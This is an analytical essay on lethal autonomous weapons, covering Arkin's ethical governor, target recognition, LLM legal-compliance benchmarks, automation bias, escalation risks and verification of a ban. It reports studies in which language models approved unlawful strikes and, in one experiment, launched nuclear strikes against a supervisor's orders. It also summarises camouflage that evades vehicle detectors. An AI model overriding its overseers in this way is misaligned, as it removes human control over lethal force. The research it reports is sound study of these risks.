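The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks a program will eventually misjudge an approaching figure less often than a soldier does. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he claims that machines can behave better than people in the same situation, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect. Testing that claim requires evidence about both soldiers and machines.

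### Arkin's evidence about soldiers

Much of Arkin's evidence comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About one in ten said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when they didn't need to. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information.

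| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation and not known how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops who were very angry or had seen heavy combat were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants, and those who had lost a team member committed more violations. Arkin concludes that normal people can't be expected to follow the laws of war in the horror of battle, even after training. A machine can be built without anger or a wish for revenge, and it has no life of its own to protect. He adds that robots could carry better sensors, combine information from more sources, and report violations by the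 troops around them.

The survey's findings are disturbing, but they have little bearing on the decision to fire. The mistreatment it measured was kicking people and breaking their property, and a robot that chooses targets would prevent neither. A robot that reported violations might prevent both, but it wouldn't need a weapon. Misidentification caused many of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and even a perfectly calm machine can make that error, for example by mistaking a sickle for a rifle.

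Arkin thinks the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 partly because people under stress ignore information that doesn't fit what they expect. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification. If that is right, the system was more accurate than the crew that day, at least about what the aircraft was.

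### One attack, as the governor would process it

Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype of an *ethical governor*, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The software sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. It can stop an attack or change the weapon and the aim, but it can't start one.

Engineers give the governor two kinds of rule. Prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking near cultural landmarks, come from the laws of war or the mission's orders. Obligations, such as an instruction to attack enemy convoys, come from the mission's orders. The governor allows an attack only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it.

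The team tried the governor on a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. In one run the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a landmark. In another it found a small enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor would process that attack as follows:

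1. *Identification.* The sensors report an enemy convoy and how certain they are. The certainty has to exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. *Prohibitions.* The convoy is inside the zone where the drone may attack, and it isn't a protected site, so no prohibition applies.
3. *Obligations.* The orders say to attack enemy convoys, so the attack may continue.
4. *Weapon and aim.* The software starts with the most effective weapon, the bomb. It tries many release points, throws out those that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and keeps the one with the least estimated harm.
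5. *Proportionality.* People have rated the targets on this mission 2 out of 5 for importance. A table allows only low civilian harm at that level. The best release point passes, so the governor permits the bomb, although the people in the taxi may die.

The fourth step has a flaw. The software moves on to a smaller weapon only if the bomb fails the test, so it never checks whether a missile would have spared the taxi. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy and endangers non-combatants within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile has a 20 per cent chance and endangers them only within 20 feet. If the missiles succeed or fail independently, firing all four has a 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, chance of destroying the convoy.

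A commander might well accept 59 per cent to avoid killing a taxi driver, and the legal duty to take precautions may require her to consider it. Programmers could make the software compare every weapon, but somebody would first have to decide how much military success to give up to save a taxi driver's life.

### What the governor leaves to others

That is the usual objection to coding proportionality. In the prototype, people make the hard judgement before take-off, when they fill in the table and rate the target. If they had rated the convoy 3, the governor would have allowed medium civilian harm as well. A human commander who watches the taxi's doors open can still change her mind about what the convoy is worth.

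A wrong identification does more damage because every later step relies on it. Suppose the system mistakes a line of aid lorries for an enemy convoy. It then detects no prohibition, applies the order to attack convoys, and leaves the aid workers out of its estimate of civilian harm because it has labelled them as enemies. Three checks that each miss one error in ten would together miss one in a thousand if they were independent, but one in ten if they all used the same mistaken label.

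Arkin's team says the design assumes that machines can learn to tell targets apart despite the fog of war. Arkin lists achieving this among the "daunting problems remaining", along with turning treaties into rules that a machine can apply in real time.

An enemy can cause such mistakes on purpose, by disguising a vehicle or copying whatever the software looks for. He can also exploit the rules without fooling any sensor, such as by parking beside a cemetery. People fall for tricks too, but an army's soldiers don't all fall for the same one. If 600 drones run the same software, a disguise that works on one probably works on all.

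Wallach objects that such a speculative idea should not be tested in war, but the two men disagree less than this suggests. Arkin told The World that he had in mind "the war after next", in total war and away from large numbers of civilians, and that he would accept a public discussion that ended in a ban. His position is sensible, but it doesn't fit his evidence well, because his robots would not have been used in many of the places where the troops in the survey were serving.

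It is also unclear whether the Pentagon ever wanted the governor. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers who hand in such a project get "little or no feedback", though officials kept talking to him.

### How well does software recognise a target?

Engineers can test much of this without a war. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test in which software must distinguish 15 types of military vehicle after training on 24 photographs of each. For seven of the types, the test includes vehicles under branches or netting. Several types are hard to tell apart because they all have a turret, a barrel and tracks.

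In other respects the test is much easier than combat. Its pictures of camouflaged vehicles come from the web, were taken close up from the ground, and show the vehicles clearly. A drone first has to find the vehicle, perhaps from a kilometre away and through smoke, after the vehicle's crew has worked hard to hide it. The test also involves identifying the type of military vehicle, but confusing two howitzers rarely matters in law, unlike confusing a howitzer with a bus.

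*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tests paint patterns designed to hide vehicles from detection software. The patterns cut detection scores by at least 47.1 per cent, even on software they weren't designed to fool. They also lowered the software's confidence scores in small physical tests with 3D-printed models and a projector. Laboratory conditions are very different from those in the field, but an enemy who wants to hide a lorry can keep trying patterns until one works.

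These patterns make software miss a vehicle, which mostly hurts the attacker. The opposite error, mistaking something harmless for a target, is more dangerous for civilians. A high overall accuracy score can hide how often each error occurs, so a useful test would report both how many tanks the software finds and how often it mistakes school buses and ambulances for targets.

### Can a language model apply the law?

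Tests of the legal steps have mostly used large language models, which armed forces are considering as advisers to commanders. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models what to do in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three language models marked the answers using checklists drawn up by military lawyers. The score is the share of legally constrained decisions that kept to the law.

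| Models | Where they ran | Decisions that kept to the law |
|---|---|---|
| Three commercial models | Company servers | 85.0–92.0% |
| Three large open models | Company servers | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models | A gaming laptop | 31.0–38.5% |
| The same small models, heavily compressed | A gaming laptop | 7.5–14.5% |

Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total, followed by attacks on protected sites at 27 per cent. This fits the worry that proportionality is the hardest rule to automate. The small models also made cruder mistakes, such as approving strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them.

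The models that did best ran on company servers, so a drone could use them only over a radio link, and a person could make the decision over the same link. If the enemy jams the link, the drone can use only what fits on board, and the small models took 17 to 31 seconds to answer and gave unlawful answers most of the time. The specialised programs on Ukrainian drones are far smaller still, but they do no legal reasoning. The 92 per cent figure is therefore more relevant to a headquarters than to a weapon.

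The exact scores are open to doubt. The three judges were also among the nine models tested, and two of them took the top two places. The lawyers' checklists and a majority vote should limit any favouritism, but other judges would have been better. The scenarios also describe in words what is on the ground, which a commander usually doesn't know. Li and colleagues report that performance fell steeply when they removed information. The scores date from early 2026, so newer models may do better.

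In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had each model play all six countries in a crisis, choosing up to three actions per country in each of 14 turns. The 30 available actions ranged from sending diplomatic messages to bombing a refugee camp. Over 30 runs per model, Llama 3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in 66.7 per cent of runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7 per cent.

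Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, a small share of the 252 actions a run allows, but even a small share matters when one of the strikes is on a hospital. The expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose during the crises, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A model that behaves well in a single test question may therefore get worse as a war goes on. But these were older, general-purpose models in something like a board game, and Drinkall doesn't claim that the results predict how a military system would behave.

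Both studies compare models with other models, so they can't show whether Arkin is right. To test his claim, researchers would have to give officers the same scenarios under the same time limits, and have lawyers mark all the answers without knowing which came from a machine. Officers might score 95 per cent or 70, and until someone measures this, it is hard to say whether a machine's 92 per cent is good or bad.

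### What people do with a machine's advice

Requiring a person to approve each attack doesn't help much if the person simply agrees with the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that it can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and they give examples from Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and military air defence. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

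*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on the problem with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they got ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether it was right.

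People who knew least about AI changed their answer after an algorithm's advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge made people overconfident.

These percentages count changed answers, not mistakes, and changing an answer is sensible if the adviser is right or if the participant was only guessing. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five right, compared with the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. People who can barely do a task have little reason to stick to their own answer, so the results probably apply more to new recruits than to trained observers.

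In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy, West Point, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, against 9.0 per cent for the survey group. In trials where the algorithm was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

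Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a less tested one, while the public hardly distinguished between them. This is encouraging, and training is a plausible reason for it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the public's 52, but the difference in how the two groups responded to testing remained after adjusting for this.

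The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but it is doubtful that this makes distrust a far bigger problem than blind trust. The figure seems to count people who were right from the start, and so had nothing to change, as having rejected the advice. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, for a total of 1,180 trials, and an algorithm gave advice in 44 per cent of them, or about 519. The study's count is 516, which is too close to 519 for the study to have excluded the trials in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice.

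Automation bias is probably worse when officers approve real attacks than it was in the experiment. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while an officer reviewing a list of targets sees the machine's answer first. The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. As targeting software improves, its users are therefore likely to get worse at catching the remaining errors.

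### Seconds per target in Gaza

The Israeli military used a program called Lavender in its war in Gaza, which searches databases of suspected combatants and helps to recommend targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an unnamed intelligence officer who said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. The military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

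Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to its rules of engagement, meaning how much certainty commanders required before an attack.

This explanation moves the problem up to the commanders without making it smaller. Suppose they accept names that are 90 per cent certain, and the software's estimates of certainty are accurate. A list of 1,000 names will contain about 100 people who aren't combatants. A reviewer might find many of them with an hour and separate evidence, but would find few in 20 seconds. The commanders chose the 90 per cent figure, so they knew roughly how many mistakes they were passing on to the reviewer.

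Records of how long reviewers looked at each name, and how many they rejected, would show which account is closer to the truth. Only the Israeli military can release them. Pressure on reviewers is growing elsewhere too. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in an American corps, using the Maven Smart System to help identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the Iraq war.

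### What makes an approval a decision?

Asaro's conditions for a human decision were time, training and information. The experiments help show how much of each a person needs. Seven or ten seconds may be enough to compare a wing with a diagram, but working out whether a man carrying a box is taking part in the fighting takes longer. The minimum time therefore has to depend on what the person must judge.

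The information a person gets has to include something besides the machine's verdict. In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, one feature was hidden and nobody could tell whether the advice was right, so Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out when they counted errors. An officer who sees only a name and a score can likewise decide whether to trust the machine but can't check it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in the same position.

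Officers also need to be able to refuse a target without being penalized. If officers have to write a report for every refusal but not for an approval, most will refuse less often. A daily quota of targets has the same effect. In the survey from Iraq, about half the troops would not commit to reporting even the killing of an innocent person, which suggests how hard it is to go against one's own unit. Refusing a target is a much smaller act, but an officer may have to do it several times a day under a commander who is impatient for results.

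An army could test whether its reviewers really judge the targets they approve by adding known false targets to the list, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers approve nearly all the false targets, they are not really making the decision, however much time the rules allow. The army would have to remove the false targets before anyone fired at them.

### Remove the person or slow the machine?

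A reviewer with time and separate evidence can catch many errors that a hurried one misses. This weakens the argument that people should be left out altogether because an officer who always agrees with the machine only adds delay. In an invented example, a program proposes 1,000 attacks, 100 of them on the wrong people. A hurried reviewer catches 10 of the 100 errors and wrongly refuses 10 good attacks. An unhurried reviewer with separate evidence catches 70 errors but wrongly refuses 90 good attacks, and another 180 legitimate targets escape during the wait.

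| Who decides | Attacks on the wrong people | Attacks on legitimate targets |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 100 | 900 |
| A hurried reviewer | 90 | 890 |
| An unhurried reviewer | 30 | 630 |

Removing the hurried reviewer adds ten wrongful attacks. Slowing the program down prevents sixty but gives up 260 legitimate targets, a little more than four for each wrongful attack avoided. A commander may decide that is too many to give up, but then she is choosing speed over accuracy, and the reviewer performs poorly because of that choice.

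The harm done by taking time for human review depends on how urgent the target is. A strike on a fuel depot can wait, so there is little excuse for hurrying the reviewer. When a missile is seconds from a ship, a hurried approval adds so little that it is more honest to let the gun fire automatically.

Removing people from the decision reduces wrongful attacks only if people cause more of these attacks than they prevent, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did if Aegis really had identified the airliner. Even then, it would have been enough to let the machine block the attack. Arkin's governor could do this with a human in the loop, because it only stops attacks. If an officer and a governor each let through one wrongful attack in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they let through one in a hundred.

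This arrangement is less suited to last-ditch defence, where a mistaken refusal to fire can sink the ship. It also works only if the officer judges independently, and an officer who has already seen the governor approve an attack will probably look less carefully. The officer should therefore answer before seeing the governor's decision, as participants did in the aircraft experiment.

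## Does the advantage last once both sides have it?

Arkin's governor and the officers who review target lists assess one attack at a time. Even if two armies got every assessment right, they could end up worse off than if neither had automated its weapons. Wallach raised this possibility in 2013, writing that the long-term consequences "may well exceed" the tactical and strategic advantages. In *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics* (2015), he argued that a single robot that accidentally started a war would wipe out all the benefits, and that a single expansionist leader who attacked because he expected to lose no troops would disprove the claim that robots save lives in the long run.

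If robots spared 10,000 soldiers and then caused a border clash that killed 200 people, they would still have saved lives. But a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a war that kills ten million people amounts to an average of 10,000 deaths a year, which could easily outweigh the lives the robots save. So Wallach's claim depends on how likely the machines are to cause a large war. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) makes the most detailed argument that they might. Altmann and Sauer both belong to ICRAC, so they write as campaigners as well as scholars.

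### How long would a lead last?

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons are easier to copy than nuclear weapons, which require ore, centrifuges and a large state programme. Autonomy is mostly software, which costs nothing to copy and which hackers can steal. Much of the hardware is also civilian, such as the laser sensors in self-driving cars, whose price had recently fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars when they wrote. They think any country that can develop its own armed drones could also obtain autonomous weapons of some kind, and they count ten countries with armed drones in 2016, up from two in 2001.

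These figures show that drones spread, but a leader could still keep its advantage. Target-recognition software works well only with suitable sensors and training pictures of the right vehicles, and someone who steals the software may get neither. Altmann and Sauer accept that quality will vary, but expect the leaders' advantage to fade. Simple equipment in the Ukraine war fits this expectation, since Ukraine soon followed Russia in using fibre-optic drones.

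Whether a short lead is worthwhile depends on how far ahead a government looks. The prisoner's dilemma omits this because each state chooses only once. If a year in the lead helps a state as much as a year of a two-sided race harms it, a three-year lead is a net gain for a government that looks five years ahead but a net loss for one that looks ten years ahead.

This calculation assumes the rival would otherwise have held back. Wallach himself expected some country to deploy crude autonomous weapons, which would give American manufacturers a reason to build better ones. In that case, American restraint wouldn't prevent the race, and the long-term harms would follow anyway.

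### Why might each side want to fire first?

Altmann wrote in 2004 that autonomous weapons would create "strong pressures for fast attack if both opponents have got them". Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, credits him with the first general description of this dynamic. In a joint article, Altmann and Sauer describe a hypothetical severe political crisis in which rivals deploy swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with one another, close together. The software has a split second to respond to signs of an attack. It may lose the swarm if it waits and the attack is real, but it may start a war if it fires and the sign was only sunlight glinting off metal.

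Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, shows how much a head start could matter. It assumes that every drone can attack any enemy drone, and that each side's losses per second depend on how many enemies are attacking. Under these assumptions, two fleets of 600 identical drones would wipe each other out. If one fleet fires first and destroys half of the other before it responds, the first fleet wins with about 520 drones left (the square root of 600² − 300²). Even if the opening attack destroys only one drone in twenty, the first fleet wins with about 190 left. Real swarms would hide, miss and run out of ammunition, so nobody should take the figures literally, but they illustrate why a programmer might worry about a one-second delay.

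This argument is in tension with Altmann and Sauer's description of swarms as cheap, disposable and resilient, because a commander has little reason to fire in a panic to save disposable machines. The pressure to fire is more believable when a swarm threatens something irreplaceable. A swarm might attack the antennas and sensors that a nuclear force depends on, or underwater drones might track its missile submarines. Altmann and Sauer doubt that an attacker would be very confident of disarming a nuclear power this way, but they think the possibility alone would make both sides more nervous.

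Altmann and Sauer also expect more deliberate surprise attacks. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones, which fighter jets can release in flight. Each drone could carry only a small explosive charge, but one large enough to kill a political leader or damage a radar. Such an attack would be cheap, risk none of the attacker's soldiers and be hard to stop. They say the temptation comes from the combination of these features, none of which is new by itself.

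Their account of runaway escalation applies only when both sides have the weapons. An army that sends autonomous drones against militants who have none doesn't risk each side's program escalating in response to the other's.

### Programs that meet for the first time

Two programs can behave sensibly in tests and still run out of control when they interact. In April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook up to $23.7 million. In a hypothetical example, one program always charges 1 per cent less than its competitor, and the other always charges 25 per cent more. Each would make one reasonable adjustment and stop if the competing price were fixed, but together they raise the price by about 24 per cent a round, so a $100 book costs about $23 million after 58 rounds.

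Nobody bought the textbook, and one of the sellers eventually intervened. The New York "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 did more damage. Share indices and major stocks collapsed, and high-speed computer trading played an essential part. Altmann and Sauer report that "circuit breakers", rules that suspend trading, then prevented a further collapse.

Testing is harder for armies than for traders. An army can test its swarm against an identical one or a guess at the enemy's software, but the enemy keeps the real software secret and may have changed it recently. Exchanges also get plenty of practice with small crashes, which happened daily when Altmann and Sauer wrote, whereas rival swarms may meet for the first time in a crisis.

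War differs from trading when someone has to stop the machines. An exchange can halt everyone's trading at once because it runs the market and sets the rules. Nobody has that power over two armies. A government can order its own swarm to stop, but it may lose the swarm if the enemy's keeps firing, so each side has a reason to wait for the other to pause first. The harm in war also includes deaths, which are permanent, whereas share prices can recover.

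In another way, the comparison with trading programs is too pessimistic, because those programs are built to trade, whereas engineers can build a weapon that does nothing unless several conditions are met. Leys argues that, with the right rules, autonomous weapons might prevent unintended escalation in a crisis. He also warns that nobody can know in advance how the weapons would behave in a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

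In the Cold War, people had time to step in. Early-warning systems gave several false alarms of nuclear attack, including one caused by a training tape loaded by accident. Officers could check these alarms because a ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber takes hours. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow could also use a hotline. Two swarms a few kilometres apart would leave no time for any of this. But the Cold War record is only partly reassuring about human judgment, because if an officer had treated a false alarm as real, there might be nobody left to study the record.

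### Accidents when nobody errs

In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Wallach gives a more general reason to expect such failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term *normal accidents* for failures that are bound to happen now and then in extremely complex systems, even when nobody does anything wrong. Wallach's main example is the March 1979 near meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

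Accidents of this kind can also happen when people and software share control and the people can't tell what the software is trying to do. Wallach cites the Global Hawk that ran off a runway in 1999 as an example. After such an accident, investigators usually blame the operators and engineers propose more automation. Wallach thinks more automation makes matters worse, because operators find it harder to anticipate a smarter machine in a more complicated setting.

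According to the more optimistic *high reliability theory*, organisations can run hazardous systems safely if they are disciplined enough about training, backups and learning from small mistakes. Wallach thinks good planners would assess a campaign using both theories, and he notes that the two assessments can differ greatly.

If rival swarms meet 1,000 times, and each meeting has a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off an accidental fight, the chance of at least one fight is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If discipline cuts the risk per meeting to one in 100,000, that chance falls to about 1 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for autonomous weapons.

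The optimistic theory is more convincing for accidents within one army than for accidents between rival armies. A Patriot crew can rehearse with friendly pilots, who also want the exercise to succeed. A rival won't join the rehearsal, and in a crisis it may try to confuse the other side's software. An army can still practise holding back its own machines, which would at least halve the problem.

### Does safety for one's own troops make war likelier?

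Wallach also worries about deliberate wars, which he says become easier to start when a country can spare its own soldiers. According to Leys, China told the CCW in 2018 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for wars to break out. UNIDIR's *Armed UAV in conflict escalation and inter state crisis* (2023) says that armed drones may lower the political threshold by giving the state that uses them the impression of lower risk. A leader may act on that impression even if it is false.

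Some evidence supports this. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites studies which found that American presidents, national security officials and the public are more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. Altmann and Sauer also say that wargames had recently confirmed the connection, citing a game run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* says the game aimed to explore how various actors might use drones and how drones would affect the behaviour of states. "Confirmed" is too strong, because an exploratory game can only suggest how leaders might reason.

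All this evidence concerns aircraft with a remote pilot. Remote control already keeps the pilot out of danger, so Wallach's demand for real-time authorization would leave a leader just as tempted to start a war. NATO suffered no casualties in its bombing campaign over Kosovo, even though its pilots were on board. Autonomy might increase the temptation by letting a government attack on a larger scale with few operators, or more stealthily because the drones keep radio silence. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

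### What American officers did after losing a drone

Whether an incident leads to war also depends on how both sides respond to it. Lin-Greenberg tested this with seven wargames, randomly assigning 28 people with military experience to teams of three to five. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

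| What the teams planned or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| A recovery operation | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
| Fear that retaliation would escalate too far | 4 | 2 |
| Fear of looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| A wish to punish, out of anger | 0 | 2 |

If aircraft type made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to strike anyway, random assignment would put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. That is suggestive for such a small study, though Lin-Greenberg doesn't treat it as a statistical test.

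The teams' conversations help explain the result. People who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". An officer whose team had lost a crew said that "the gloves are off". The drone teams still proposed protests, sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force, and one threatened to strike if Katunia did it again. The teams that did strike tried to limit the damage. One chose a single missile launcher as its target and planned to hit it from friendly airspace.

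Lin-Greenberg then gave 158 American officers a similar scenario in a survey, with five possible responses ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the pilot had been rescued, so deaths can't be the whole explanation.

The study has several limits. All the players were Americans with military experience, and a president who has to face voters might respond differently. Katunia was fictional and never hit back. Lin-Greenberg also expects patience to run out if a country keeps losing drones, especially if it has few of them. More importantly for Wallach's argument, the drone was unarmed and had hurt nobody, so the study doesn't show how officers would respond if a machine killed their people by mistake.

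Governments have behaved in much the same way. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk drone that had cost about $130 million. President Trump said afterwards that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". He said he called off a planned strike because it would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

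The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident didn't start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. That is probably part of the reason, and Trump's words support it. But the United States still planned a strike even though the drone had no crew, and a president may have other reasons to avoid a war with Iran. Losing a crew also doesn't always lead to bombing. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force but did not attack.

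Drones may therefore make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. Lin-Greenberg expects this, according to Boston University's account of his talk, *The Remote Revolution*. He calls it a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they don't bear the consequences. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone.

Whether drones lead to more wars depends on how much they change the number of clashes and the chance that a clash becomes a war. If they cut that chance by two-thirds, wars become rarer unless clashes at least triple. If clashes quadruple, there are a third more wars than before. Nobody has measured both effects for the same countries, so Wallach could be right about the barriers to using force and still be wrong that drones lead to more wars.

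### What happens when machines decide

People made all the decisions in Lin-Greenberg's games. A wargame published in 2020 by RAND, an American research organisation, comes closer to Altmann and Sauer's worry. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Wong and colleagues, reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation during play. The study was exploratory, so it is better evidence that this could happen than of how often it would.

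*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two more recent experiments that put language models in charge of simulated countries. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models play national leaders who could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that models with better reasoning were not reliably safer.

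These results, like Drinkall's simulated crises, are a good reason not to let a language model advise a president unsupervised. They are much less informative about swarms, because a drone's control software reacts to sensor readings in a fraction of a second and doesn't deliberate about foreign policy. The models in these experiments are also already old. The rare nuclear choices still matter, because a government that puts a system in charge for years gives it many chances to make a rare mistake.

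Michael Horowitz argues in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that the effect on stability depends on how much leaders fear losing control of their weapons. A leader who doubts she could stop her own swarm has a reason to keep it away from the border during a crisis, just as US Navy commanders were reluctant to fire a missile they didn't trust. If she trusts it too much, she may send it forward, creating the danger that Altmann and Sauer describe.

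But fear of losing control can also lead a government to give its forces advance permission to fire, if it expects to lose contact with them. In October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 had authority to use its nuclear torpedo without asking the Kremlin, and its crew had been out of contact for two days. A jammed drone swarm with standing orders would be in a similar position, but with no one on board who could refuse to fire, as the officer Vasily Arkhipov did on B-59.

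### How much of this rests on evidence?

Officers in war games and surveys respond less violently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, and real governments seem to do the same. This is the best-supported effect, and it counts at least partly against Wallach. There is also reasonable evidence that leaders are more willing to send drones in the first place, though most of it comes from the United States. Neither finding is about autonomy, because people controlled the aircraft in both cases.

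The pressure to fire first and the runaway exchange between swarms are inferences from markets, false alarms and models of combat, with RAND's game as the most direct support. Two large autonomous forces have never faced each other in a crisis that could test these inferences, so they may still be right. These two effects matter most to Wallach's claim because they could lead to the largest wars.

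Researchers could test part of this in simulation. Separate teams could write control software for two rival swarms, without seeing each other's work, and run the programs against each other thousands of times. The number of fights that began without anyone ordering them would give a first estimate of the risk. If they repeated the runs with a rule that a person must approve the first shot, they could also measure how many of those fights the rule prevents, and how many more drones a side loses when it alone follows the rule.

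## Can a ban hold when a rival gains by breaking it?

If only one side makes its weapons wait for a person's approval, it may lose more drones than its rival. Governments will therefore want a way to tell whether a rival is following the same rule. Arms inspectors usually look for physical things, such as missile silos or traces of nerve agent in a factory, but to check for autonomy they have to look for an instruction in a program.

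### What an inspector can see

A drone with terminal guidance already carries the camera, computer and steering it needs to attack by itself. The pilot only has to choose which truck it follows. A programmer can remove that step with a few lines of code, for instance by making the drone follow the first object its software classifies as a truck with 90 per cent confidence. An army could show an inspector the version that waits for the pilot and load the other version the next day.

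Making the software choose targets well takes far more work. It requires large sets of training pictures and many test flights, which foreign intelligence services may notice. But an army that gives its pilots software for spotting targets has already done most of this work, and hardly anyone proposes to ban such software.

A drone's hardware gives a few clues about whether a person approved its attack. A drone with neither an aerial nor a fibre-optic cable can't receive approval after take-off. But an officer may have picked the spot it flies to, so the missing aerials on the Russian aircraft in Zaporizhzhia didn't settle who chose the target. And a drone with an aerial can attack without using it.

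In September 2026 the CCW's expert group closed one loophole. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. An army therefore can't take a drone out of the category by promising to fly it by hand. But the category now probably includes many drones that armies do fly by hand, and few governments would ban all of those. A workable rule has to cover how armies use the drones, which inspectors can't determine by examining them in a hangar.

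Governments don't want to disclose their software either. At the same meeting, Turkey put on record that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data. This reluctance is reasonable, since an enemy who knew what the software looks for could work out how to fool it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that even after a strike, public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved.

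### Keeping a record of each attack

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, both members of ICRAC, proposed checking attacks instead of weapons. In outline, their scheme works like this:

1. When an operator approves an attack, the control station saves the video on the screen, the chosen target, the time and the operator's identity.
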